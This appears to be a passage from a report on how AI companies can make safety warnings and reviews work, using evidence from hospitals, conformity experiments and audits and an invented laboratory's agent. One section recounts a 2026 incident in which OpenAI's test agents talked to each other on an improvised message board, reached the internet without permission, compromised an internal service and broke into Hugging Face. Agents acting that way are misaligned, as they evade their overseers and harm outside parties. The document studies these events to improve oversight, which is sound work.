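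Recent work has not settled whether practice helps junior staff speak up. *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* tested respiratory therapy students at two Canadian colleges. All had ordinary teaching on speaking up, and a randomly chosen half also practised on a computer simulation. Two weeks later, they watched a senior anaesthetist persist with a failing procedure. Students counted as speaking up only if they objected clearly three times. Of those with extra practice, 18 of 23 did so, compared with 19 of 27 of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a second test months later, the figures were 9 of 16 and 10 of 18.

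Results differed more between the colleges than between the groups. In the first test, 19 of 20 students spoke up at one college and 18 of 30 at the other. The researchers later learned that an instructor at the first college had encouraged students throughout their course to challenge authority. They heard this in informal conversations and had not planned to study it, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a respected senior reviewer who welcomes objections every week could do more than a yearly workshop.

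In the second test, a doctor broke the rules of sterility three times, the last time by using a tube he had taken out of a bin. Many of the students who kept quiet had not noticed, though some had been looking straight at him. Training in courage cannot help people who have not noticed the problem, and about half of Hofling's compliant nurses had not noticed theirs either.

Two other recent studies relied on staff's own reports, so they don't show whether anyone objected more often. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, a 2026 review, describes a Swiss trial in which operating-room staff who trained in simulations reported more willingness to speak up than staff who watched videos. Neither group felt significantly safer speaking up to colleagues after the training. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (2026) reports that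 nurses, technicians and anaesthesia staff said structured briefings during operations made it easier to speak up. Trainee surgeons, whose ratings were already high, reported no change.

Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, summarise the gains found in reviews of efforts to get staff to speak up as "modest, uneven and difficult to sustain". Taylor et al. (2024) partly blame the habit of training junior staff to be brave while ignoring the leader's responsibility to make objecting safe. An AI company can still teach reviewers how to object, since a short course costs little, but it should put more effort into how it runs the meeting.

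### What one ally can do

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched another line in length. People who answered alone were almost always right. But each student sat among actors, and when the actors all gave the same wrong answer aloud, the students agreed with them about 37% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer instead, the students made about a quarter as many errors. Students also answered correctly more often when one actor gave a different wrong answer from the rest.

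The basic effect seems robust. In 2023 Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

Asch's participants were strangers judging the lengths of lines, with nothing to lose by disagreeing. Safety reviewers are often unsure of the answer, so they have better reasons to defer to a colleague, and they have to keep working with the people they contradict. Even so, Asch found that people conformed less when one other person in the group gave the right answer. That is a good argument for giving every important question to at least two reviewers, because someone who has seen the same problem is a natural ally.

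In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard ran a version of Asch's conformity experiment in which some students wrote down their own answer before hearing anyone else's. These students went along with the wrong majority far less often. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for having reviewers write down their judgments before a meeting. But when Moore and colleagues tested auditors, forming a view first did not detectably help them resist a client. Written judgments should therefore protect a junior reviewer from the chair better than they protect the whole group from the sponsor.

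Some companies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with sincere dissent and found that groups thought of more and better ideas when they faced a person who really disagreed. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. They could treat the objections as a performance, since nobody in the room held them.

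An appointed critic may still be better than none. Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in 1990 and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that received only an expert's recommendation. The invented laboratory could appoint a devil's advocate when all four reviewers want to release the agent, but a devil's advocate should not replace a reviewer who has doubts of her own.

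### Answering to someone whose opinion is unknown

People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their opinions towards it. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock found that having to justify a judgment makes people more careful and self-critical only under particular conditions. They must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and more concerned with the reasoning than with a particular result. People who commit to a judgment before learning that they must explain it mostly put their effort into defending it.

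Reviewers nearly always know what the sponsor wants. If the chief product officer is the first person to read their finding, they may soften it without meaning to. They should know from the start that they will explain their reasoning to the board's safety committee. The committee's members should not comment on the launch until they have read the finding, which is hard to arrange at a company whose directors have praised the product in public. The benefit may also be modest. Earlier research found that accountability helps people abandon failing projects, but an attempt to replicate that finding failed.

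### The procedure

The review meeting procedure below applies these findings. No one has tested it, or any of its steps, on AI safety reviewers, so the table gives the best evidence for each step from other settings.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers on each question | They examine the records separately and do not compare notes before the meeting | Direct for the effect of an ally, from Asch's students. Inferred for complex technical questions |
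| Private written judgments | Every reviewer answers the same questions in writing before hearing the others | Direct for simple judgments, from Deutsch and Gerard |
| Sponsor answers questions, then leaves | The reviewers deliberate alone, as a clinical trial's monitoring committee does | Inferred from Lerner and Tetlock, and from medical practice |
| Most senior reviewer speaks last | Discussion starts with the most junior person | Inferred from research on conformity |
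| Agreed phrases for a challenge | Anyone can use them, and the chair must respond | Direct but mixed, from simulated operations |
| Dissent on the record | A reviewer who disagrees writes her own statement | Inferred from accountability research and from disputes such as the one over Enron |

The written judgments need a short form, or reviewers will produce essays that nobody can compare. For the agent it could ask:

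1. What caused the six skips, and which recordings show it?
2. How often would the same thing happen to customers?
3. Should the reviewers release the agent, place a hold, or ask for more evidence?
4. What would change your mind?

The form includes the last question because writing down an opinion makes people slower to abandon it, even when the others are right. Reviewers should be free to change their answers during the meeting. The meeting's secretary also keeps the original forms, so a later reader can see who changed their mind and why.

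The secretary reads the reviewers' written answers aloud in random order, without names. With four reviewers, people will often guess who wrote what, so anonymity alone gives little protection. The greater benefit is that the chair hears any doubts before she commits to an opinion in front of everyone.

The sponsor and the product team should stay reachable after they leave the room, because they may know something that settles a question quickly. If the reviewers need to know which version of the agent ran on a certain day, the secretary can send the question and read out the reply. The sponsor should not return to hear the argument. The most senior reviewer can also supply facts at any time, but she should give her opinion only after the others have given theirs. She may well be the best judge in the room, because the final-year trainees in Sydor's experiment did better than their juniors,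 but her opinion counts just as much when she gives it last.

The laboratory can base its agreed phrases on the two-challenge rule. A reviewer who thinks the discussion has passed over a danger says, "I have a safety concern about this." If the answer does not satisfy her, she says, "I still have that concern, and I want a recorded answer." The chair may not move on until somebody has answered. The phrases are flat so that using them seems like procedure, not an accusation. They are also harder to mistake for a request for information than the polite questions Ontario's trainees asked. Only 3 of the 34 Canadian students used any of their set phrases in the second test, so the laboratory should print its own on every agenda rather than rely on people to remember them.

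A reviewer who still disagrees at the end writes and signs a statement of up to a page, which goes to everyone who receives the finding. Nobody else may edit it, so her view cannot be misreported, as Carl Bass's was. A written objection may one day appear in court, which may worry the company's lawyers, but if they persuade reviewers to keep their doubts out of the file, the board will not see those doubts either.

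The laboratory also needs to decide how many reviewers must agree to place a hold. Requiring two of the four is a reasonable compromise for the agent. Under a majority rule, three reviewers who have not looked at the evidence can outvote one who has good evidence, while letting any single reviewer place a hold would allow an eccentric to stop every launch. The two-reviewer rule also gives a reviewer with a doubt a reason to persuade one colleague instead of giving up. A lone dissenter's statement still goes to the board's safety committee.

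All this takes each reviewer perhaps half a day, mostly spent reading the recordings. For a minor update, two reviewers could fill in the form and meet only if their answers differ.

### The agent's review, held two ways

On day 18 the four reviewers meet to discuss the 6 skips in 200 trials. Two of them have each found something the other doesn't know. The most junior reviewer noticed, while watching the recordings, that all 6 skips happened during the 10 trials in which the laboratory's network failed briefly. A second reviewer knows from the sales plan that most customers will run the agent on their phones, where the company expects the connection to drop during about 15% of actions.

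In the first version, the reviewers write nothing down beforehand. The chair, the most senior reviewer, talked to the engineers that morning and opens the meeting by saying the laboratory's network spoiled the test. The next most senior reviewer agrees. The junior reviewer asks whether anyone has looked into the connection. The chair takes this as support and says the engineers are repairing it. The reviewer who read the sales plan sees no reason to mention phones.

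They place a hold and ask for 300 new trials on a stable network, so that the fault cannot spoil the test again. The agent never skipped a confirmation while its connection was steady, so it will probably pass whether or not the engineers have fixed the real problem. The laboratory then releases it to customers whose connections often drop.

In the second version, all four fill in the form that morning. The chair writes that the network caused the skips and that the laboratory should repeat the test. The junior reviewer writes that the agent skipped 6 confirmations in the 10 trials where the connection failed and none in the other 190. The form asks about customers, and the second reviewer answers that they will lose their connection during 15% of actions.

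The secretary reads out the forms, and one of the reviewers multiplies the two rates. If the agent skips 60% of confirmations when the connection drops, and the connection drops 15% of the time, the agent would skip about 9% of confirmations for customers (0.60 × 0.15), nine times the agreed limit. The 60% figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from ten trials, but even if the true figure were 30%, the agent would skip 4.5% of confirmations.

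The chief product officer joins them for half an hour. He confirms the 15% and explains that the agent loses its record of pending confirmations when it reconnects, so the engineers now know what to fix. After he leaves, the reviewers discuss the condition for lifting the hold. The junior reviewer speaks first and proposes breaking the connection in 45 of the 300 new trials, to match the 15% that customers will experience. The chair speaks last, says she was wrong about the network, and agrees to the proposal.

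The second meeting goes better partly because the example gives two people useful facts to contribute. A rough calculation shows how much the procedure might matter when they have to find those facts first. Suppose each reviewer who studies the recordings has a 60% chance of spotting the pattern, and a reviewer who has spotted it has only a 50% chance of saying so clearly once the chair has blamed the laboratory's network.

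| Chance that the meeting hears about the pattern | One reviewer studies the recordings | Two reviewers study them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Chair speaks first, nothing in writing | 30% | 51% |
| Written judgments first | 60% | 84% |

Both percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the two reviewers as independent. People with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the second reviewer would add less than the table suggests. It helps to choose two with different backgrounds, such as a software engineer and someone who has worked with customers.

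Written judgments also fail if the chair gives her opinion beforehand, or if reviewers agree among themselves on what to write. The secretary should therefore collect the forms before anyone discusses the result with the group. If the chair has already told the others what she thinks, she should say so at the start of the meeting and let someone else run it.

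## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the work

Many warnings begin before anyone has collected the evidence that a review meeting starts with, when an engineer sees something strange in a test and has no authority to stop it. Her warning has to get through five steps before anything changes.

| Step | What has to happen | How it might fail at the invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees the sign | The agent tries to log in to the payroll system during a test, but nobody reads that part of the record |
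| Interpreting | Someone realises it may be dangerous | An engineer reads it and assumes a colleague set it up |
| Telling | She informs someone with more power | She mentions it at lunch to another engineer, who doesn't know whose job it is either |
| Being heard | That person takes it seriously | The chief product officer replies that agents always do odd things in tests |
| Acting | Someone stops the work in time | He agrees that it matters and calls a meeting for Thursday |

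A warning leads to action only if all five steps work, so small weaknesses compound. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of warnings lead to action (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Making one step perfect raises that to 41%. A company that buys better monitoring software or sets up a hotline, and changes nothing else, should expect a modest improvement.

### Emergency teams that ward staff can call

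Hospitals have closely studied how warnings reach someone who can act on them, because patients often show signs of trouble well before they collapse. Traditionally, a worried nurse told a junior doctor, who told a more senior one. According to the review *Rapid response systems*, passing a problem up the ranks often takes hours or even days. In 1989, Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced a medical emergency team that ward staff could call directly.

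The largest test of the idea is the MERIT trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005). The investigators randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to set up a team, while the other 11 carried on as before. Staff at the 12 hospitals had four months of lectures, videos and reminders, and wore the criteria for calling the team on their identity badges. Most of the criteria were measurements, such as a heart rate above 140, but staff could also call because they were seriously worried about a patient.

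Over the next six months, the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. Patients did not clearly benefit. Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care totaled 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

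Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, even though staff had permission to call, had a number to ring and wore the rules for calling around their necks.

The low call rate is only one possible reason for the disappointing result. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET)*, thought the most likely explanation was that the trial was too small. The events it counted were rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals, so detecting a 30% reduction would have taken more than 100 hospitals. The criteria may also have been poor. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, notes that fewer than half of the MERIT patients who urgently needed intensive care had met them.

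Researchers have since studied where the process of calling for help fails. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* divides the failures into detection, recording and action. A 2017 Australian study by Sprogis and colleagues, which *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* summarises, examined the 24 hours before 200 emergency calls. In 157 cases, the patient had already crossed a lower threshold requiring urgent review by a doctor. For 136 of those patients, the researchers found no record of the first crossing. Some nurses may have acted without writing it down, but the next shift would not have known there had been a warning.

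Staff call more often once they are used to a team. After 12 months of preparation, one hospital had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times MERIT's rate, and fewer of its patients died in the long term after major surgery (*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*). Another service reached 144 calls per 1,000 admissions between 2012 and 2014, according to *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service*. In 2015 Maharaj and colleagues pooled the available studies and found fewer deaths and cardiac arrests in hospitals with such teams. But most of those studies compared a hospital with its own past, and MERIT's hospitals had improved over time with or without a team.

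An AI company can borrow MERIT's method to measure how often people fail to give a warning. MERIT started with patients who met the criteria and counted how many calls followed. A Portuguese study, *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, started with the calls and found that staff had failed to call properly in 22.1% of them. That method misses patients for whom nobody called. The invented laboratory could take 50 test runs in which an agent did something that should have prompted a warning, and count how many warnings arrived. If only 15 did, a low number of hotline calls would suggest that people are not reporting problems, rather than that there are few problems to report.

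### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills, 13, died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021 after her family had repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. Under the scheme named after her, patients, families and staff can ask a different team for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel.

*Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports more than 19,000 calls under Martha's Rule between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so July's calls amount to roughly one for every 900 admissions. After a pilot in seven hospital trusts, which needed no extra clinical staff, the health service plans to extend the scheme to all emergency departments by March 2028.

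NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the first 13,481 calls:

| Who called | Calls | Share in which the patient was acutely deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

In 2,504 cases, nearly one call in five, reviewers found acute deterioration and changed the patient's treatment or moved the patient to more specialised care. Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine readings such as heart rate and temperature. From June 2025 they also recorded whether the latest score would have triggered a review without the call. In 81% of the deterioration calls with a recorded score, the score would not have triggered a review, and more than two-thirds of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. People at the bedside noticed things that the measurements did not reflect,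 much as OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about GPT-4o when its automated results looked good.

These figures have no comparison group. Some patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later, and NHS England warns against using the data to compare the scheme with early warning scores. A three-year evaluation began in July 2026. Staff made only 14% of the calls, although theirs were the most accurate. This may mean they have other ways to get help, or that they find it awkward to call a second team to a colleague's patient.

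In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse writes that her hospital had run a similar service for six years and typically received five to ten calls a month. As more people heard of the scheme, more of them rang about complaints and waiting times. An AI company should expect similar calls and give staff somewhere else to take a grievance about workload or a disagreement over research priorities, so that these don't take up the time of the people who answer safety calls.

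### Bad news and the managers who don't hear it

Telling a stranger on another team that the project is in trouble is easier than telling your own boss. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the "mum effect", a reluctance to pass on bad news. In their experiments, people who took a telephone message for a stranger were more willing to pass on good news than bad, even though they had caused neither.

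Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They worried about seeming negative and about damaging relationships, and some thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small, but the last reason matters when designing a warning system, because protection from retaliation does not help an employee who expects her manager to ignore the warning.

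A reviewer who expects her warning to be ignored is sometimes right. Researchers who study failing IT projects call it the "deaf effect" when a decision-maker ignores or overrules a warning and carries on. In a 2006 experiment by Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, people took bad news more seriously when it came from someone they found credible.

Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) asked people to play a manager whose troubled IT project had drawn a warning from an internal auditor. Those who saw the auditor as a collaborative partner found the warning more relevant, and were less inclined to continue the project despite it, than those who saw the auditor as an opponent.

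Reviewers who get on well with a sponsor, such as the chief product officer, may be heard more readily, but they may also be slower to object. Moore and colleagues found that the advisers in their study leaned towards the side they had worked for. The experiment was also a role play, and nobody in it had a real product to lose.

The laboratory can get some of the benefit by having the three specialists on the agent team, who already know the officer, explain a warning to him, preferably with a way to fix the problem, while someone he does not work with decides whether the tests stop. It is safer still if the work stops unless someone answers the warning, because then a manager cannot keep the work going by ignoring the warning.

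### What people at OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the previous month's break-in at Hugging Face. Most of it is about the models and computer systems, but it also records what the company's staff saw and decided.

| Date in 2026 | What people found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for each other, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's account of the weeks before the break-in mentions no response |
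| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed the night before, and responders discovered that agents had compromised it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered | The company restarted its tests of hacking skills |
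| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders investigated, stopped the tests and within a day linked them to the break-in |

Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

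The break-in began two weeks after the decision of 27 June. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the events of May, June and early July as missed chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the May observation and the June alert among the warning signs the company missed. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR and Redwood Research also examined the incident, but concentrated on what the models had done.

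Staff noticed the activity, and on 27 June the responders correctly traced it to a test of hacking skills. That may have reassured them, because such a test produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking. The same alert from an agent filling in a spreadsheet would probably have worried them more. It takes some imagination to recognise a new problem when the behaviour is expected but the place it occurs is not, and the on-call staff had to do this in the middle of a shift.

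The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it eight days later, when they were dealing with a compromised service. They repaired the damage they could see, and the tests resumed.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the problem. OpenAI writes that this sort of behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take experts in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. When four teams each understand part of a problem, each can reasonably assume that another is responsible for the decision. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams respond and who may pause the work, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

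None of this is evidence of sponsor pressure. In its account of these decisions, OpenAI does not mention anyone asking the responders to keep a test running for the sake of a launch, and the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The tests resumed only two days after responders found the compromised service, which could reflect either hurry or confidence in the repair. Whether sponsors applied pressure remains an open question, because OpenAI wrote the account itself and The New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed warnings about model testing.

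The distinction affects the remedy, so a company that blames every missed warning on cowardly staff or ruthless executives will fix the wrong thing. Job protection would not have helped a responder who sincerely thought the activity was harmless, and the July team still would not have known what the June team had seen if the company had added a new reporting line. Those people needed clearer triggers, a shared record and a rule about what to do when unsure.

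### Pausing after 30 minutes of doubt

OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. It is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions to more of its training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. At any hour, the most severe alerts page responders who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

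Under a rule like OpenAI's, work stops if nobody can settle an argument about whether to continue within half an hour. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The night before the Challenger launch, the burden was instead on Morton Thiokol's engineers, who had to show that launching was unsafe.

Whether it would have stopped the test on 27 June depends on what the responders took "false positive" to mean. The alert accurately described what the agents were doing. But a tired responder who has traced an alert to a known test may well file it as false because it has an explanation. It would be safer to pause unless the responders can show that the system stayed within its limits. Explaining where the activity came from would then not be enough.

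The word "expects" also leaves some discretion. The research team that helps to assess an alert may be running the experiment and want it to finish. The 30-minute rule also covers only stopping work, but what mattered on 7 July was restarting it. The responders had halted part of the work and fixed what they found, but they needed a reason to ask whether the agents might have another way out.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, had they been running. The company made this estimate knowing what to look for, so the monitors may do less well in the next incident, which will look different. A day's warning is ample if people pause the work after half an hour, but it would have helped little if they had made the same decision as on 27 June, when they had two weeks' warning.

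### An escalation ladder

*In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards* describes two levels of response in New South Wales hospitals. A doctor promptly reviews patients with milder warning signs, and the emergency team responds to serious ones. The following ladder for the invented laboratory is similar but adds two levels, for disputes and for dangers to outsiders.

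| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd event | The system does something that the project team cannot explain | The engineer running the work and the duty reviewer | 4 hours | It becomes a possible breach |
| Possible breach | The system may have reached data or machines outside its task, evaded monitoring or caused harm, or a second odd event occurs within a week | The duty reviewer and the duty security engineer, either of whom can pause the work alone | 30 minutes | The work pauses |
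| Disputed pause | The sponsor wants to restart before the responders are satisfied | The head of review | 24 hours | The pause continues |
| Outside danger or blocked warning | People outside the company may be at risk, or someone tells staff to drop a warning | The chair of the board's safety committee | 12 hours | The pause continues, and the duty security engineer warns anyone at risk |

The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's rule, and the other limits are judgment calls. Nobody has tested an escalation ladder like this at an AI company.

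An odd event that nobody resolves escalates automatically, because people easily let the milder kind of warning lapse, as happened with the patients in Sprogis's study. The trigger for a second odd event within a week would catch a pattern like the one at OpenAI, where each sign may have seemed tolerable alone, but only if the signs came within a week of each other. To connect signs a month apart, the laboratory also needs a single log. Whoever answers an alert reads the earlier entries for the same system before deciding anything.

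Anyone, including contractors, can call and can start at whichever level fits. A junior engineer who thinks the agent has reached customers' data calls the duty reviewer without asking her manager or the chief product officer. The chief product officer hears about the call when the responders do. He can give them facts, which they should welcome, but he cannot close the warning or choose who investigates it. If he disagrees with a pause, he goes to the head of review, and then can ask the chief executive for an override under the usual rule.

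Within a day, the responders tell the caller what they found and did. If she hears nothing, she may conclude that calling is pointless, as some employees in the 2003 interviews had. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can take the warning up a level herself.

Before work restarts, someone who does not run it has to write down what caused the event, how a test showed that the fix removed that cause, and what explains every open entry in the log. At OpenAI, having to explain every open entry might have alerted the leaders to the message board before 7 July.

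Stopping a system can itself do harm. If the agent is halfway through moving a customer's money, cutting it off may leave the payment incomplete, and some customers may rely on a live product around the clock. The laboratory should decide beforehand what a pause means for each system. For the agent after launch, it could mean switching to the fallback version that cannot make payments or delete files. The engineers should also test the switch from time to time, since an untested one may not work when it is needed.

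Suppose that on day 15, while the 200 trials are still running, a monitor reports that the agent has tried to log in to the payroll system. The alert reaches the duty reviewer and the duty security engineer at 9 pm. The engineer running the trials tells them it is "just the test". By 9:30 they know that the login attempt came from the test, but not whether it succeeded, so they pause the trials.

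The chief product officer calls at 9:45 because he needs the results on day 18. The reviewer tells him what they are checking and asks who else might know about the payroll system. One of his engineers remembers that an old test script contains a payroll address. The security engineer confirms that the login failed and that the agent read nothing. A colleague deletes the address, and the head of review approves the restart at 11:30. The pause has lasted two hours, so the team has lost about three of the day's 40 trials.

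A company with 12 safety specialists can assign each of them this duty one week in 12. With only three, each would be on duty every third week and would soon be short of sleep. A small company could pay an outside security firm to answer warnings at night, or let the monitors pause a test automatically and have someone look at it in the morning.

### What false alarms cost

The payroll login was a false alarm, and a laboratory that pauses whenever it is unsure will have many of them. Twenty two-hour pauses a month add up to 40 hours. A test that runs day and night has about 720 hours in a month, so if every alarm stops the same test, that test loses between 5% and 6% of its time. If the alarms are spread over ten such tests and each stops only the test concerned, the laboratory loses about half a percent of its total testing time.

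The alarms burden people more than the computers' idle hours suggest. If three people work on each alarm, the 20 alarms take 120 hours of their time, some of it in the middle of the night.

A real incident also stops work. After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the whole family of research models involved, and it later paused one kind of training for about two weeks. Two weeks is 336 hours, or a little over eight months of false alarms at 40 hours a month. If pausing early prevents one such stoppage every eight months, it saves the laboratory about as much time as the false alarms take up. If serious incidents are rarer than that, the argument for pausing rests on the harm to other people, such as Hugging Face's losses, which would not have appeared in OpenAI's schedule.

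False alarms also wear down the people who answer them. If the laboratory has 240 false alarms a year and one real incident, a responder who calls every alarm false will be right more than 99% of the time. By contrast, about a third of all calls and 60% of staff calls under Martha's Rule in hospitals involve acute deterioration. Many of the remaining calls still uncover delayed tests or problems with medication.

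The laboratory can reduce false alarms by reviewing its alarms every month. If 15 out of 20 come from one monitor that mistakes software updates for intrusions, an engineer should repair that monitor. Raising the threshold for every alarm would also reduce the number, but it would suppress some real ones. The sponsor should have no say in setting that threshold. A central budget should cover the hours lost to alarms. If the agent team has to make up the time itself, its engineers will soon learn to explain away warning signs before anyone is paged.

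## Checking whether reviews are still independent

Suppose the invented laboratory adopted these rules two years ago, and its reviewers have since approved all 40 projects they judged. The board wants to know whether the projects were safe or the reviewers have stopped objecting, but the approval record would be the same in either case.

### What 40 approvals out of 40 can rule out

Reviewers who put 7% of projects on hold would approve 40 in a row about 5% of the time (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the laboratory's true hold rate could therefore be anything from zero to about 7%. The board would need about 300 approvals in a row to lower that upper limit to 1%, for the same reason that the agent needed 300 clean trials.

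Whether a hold rate of, say, 3% is too low depends on how many projects deserved a hold. To find out, the board can ask an outside engineer to re-examine ten of the 40 projects, picked at random. The engineer should work from the files as they stood on the day of the decision, without knowing how the product fared, because warnings look more obvious after a failure. If two of the ten had a fault that should have stopped the launch, that would be evidence that the hold rate is too low, which the board could not get from counting approvals.

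The engineer then checks whether the reviewers' notes mention each fault. If the reviewers recorded a fault but left it out of their finding, someone may have put pressure on them. If they never noticed it, they probably need better tests or more time.

A record without holds can also be a good sign. Engineers may fix faults early because they expect a strict review, and sponsors may withdraw weak projects before reviewers see them. The laboratory should therefore count withdrawn projects and requests for more data as well as formal holds. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, delayed more models by asking questions than by making formal requests.

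### Records to keep

| Record | What might worry the board | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | None in two years | Reviewers who want to look strict can place holds on minor projects and leave important ones alone |
| Overrides | Several for the same sponsor | A sponsor who gets reviewers to lift their own holds never needs an override |
| Changes to draft findings | Findings become milder after the sponsor comments | Sponsors mostly report errors that hurt them, so honest corrections also make findings milder |
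| Time allowed | Reviews shorter than the agreed minimum | Reviewers may have ten days on paper but spend eight of them on other work |
| Dissent | No written objections | The reviewers may agree, or one habitual objector may account for every dissent on file |
| Staff departures | Three of the 12 reviewers leave in a year | If 15% of all staff leave each year, a group of 12 would lose three or more about 26% of the time by chance |

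The drafts are probably the most useful of these records, because they show what reviewers thought before anyone objected. Suppose the sponsor's comments led to 12 changes last year, 11 of which made a finding milder. An auditor can look for the evidence behind each change. If the reviewers withdrew a failure rate because the test had used an old version of the agent, a log should show which version was tested. If they changed "serious" to "minor" and no new evidence is on file, the auditor should ask them why, without the sponsor in the room.

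Outsiders can make a similar comparison. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal team's review. METR could therefore read the internal team's draft before the public saw the review.

The board should not set targets for any of these numbers. If reviewers learn that directors expect two holds a year, they can easily supply two. The board should also have someone outside management interview reviewers and ask them directly about pressure. Boeing learned from a survey, rather than from its certifiers' approvals, that they were under pressure.

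### Planting defects

A more direct check is to give reviewers files with known faults and count how many they report. Colleges in Gujarat checked pollution auditors in a similar way, by repeating their readings. Suppose the head of internal audit takes 20 old project files and hides a serious fault in each. For example, one test report claims 300 trials but includes records for only 240. Ten files name the chief product officer as the sponsor, and the other ten name nobody. The reviewers report 9 of the 10 faults in the files with no named sponsor, but only 6 of the 10 in the files that name him.

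The gap is only weak evidence of deference to the chief product officer, because reviewers who ignored the name would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The board should neither accuse the reviewers nor clear them until it has more cases. If the true rates are 90% and 60%, the laboratory would need about 38 files of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

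To avoid preparing 76 doctored files, the auditor could write six short ones and give all six to each of the 12 reviewers, with the sponsor's name on a randomly chosen half of the copies of each file. That yields 36 judgments with the sponsor's name and 36 without, and an unusually hard file affects both groups equally. The judgments are not fully independent, since one careless reviewer would contribute six of them, so the analysis must account for who made each one. At an hour per file, the exercise takes 72 hours of reviewers' time.

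Some of the test files should have no planted fault, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when. The auditor should use copies of finished projects so that no planted fault can reach a customer. The auditor should report results for the group as a whole and keep them out of individual appraisals.

Reviewers feel much less pressure from a name on a cover page than from the chief product officer standing at their desk. They may also take extra care if they suspect a test. Equal scores would therefore not prove that the reviewers can resist a determined sponsor, but a large, repeated gap would be good evidence that they cannot.

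AI companies already let outsiders test their software by attacking it. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. No AI company appears to have published a similar test of its reviewers.

### Who would do the checking

Internal audit is the natural choice for checking whether reviews are still independent, because it is independent of management. Schuett argues that it could also give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks and give whistleblowers someone to contact. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these links are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

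In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide what auditors might examine into three levels. They judge how quickly each kind of result goes out of date and how much it interferes with launches.

| Level | Task at the invented laboratory | Goes out of date | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rerun some of the agent's trials and check the test itself | Quickly | High |
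| System | Set off an alert at night and see whether anyone pauses the work | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Follow the agent's finding from the first draft to the final signature | Slowly | Low |

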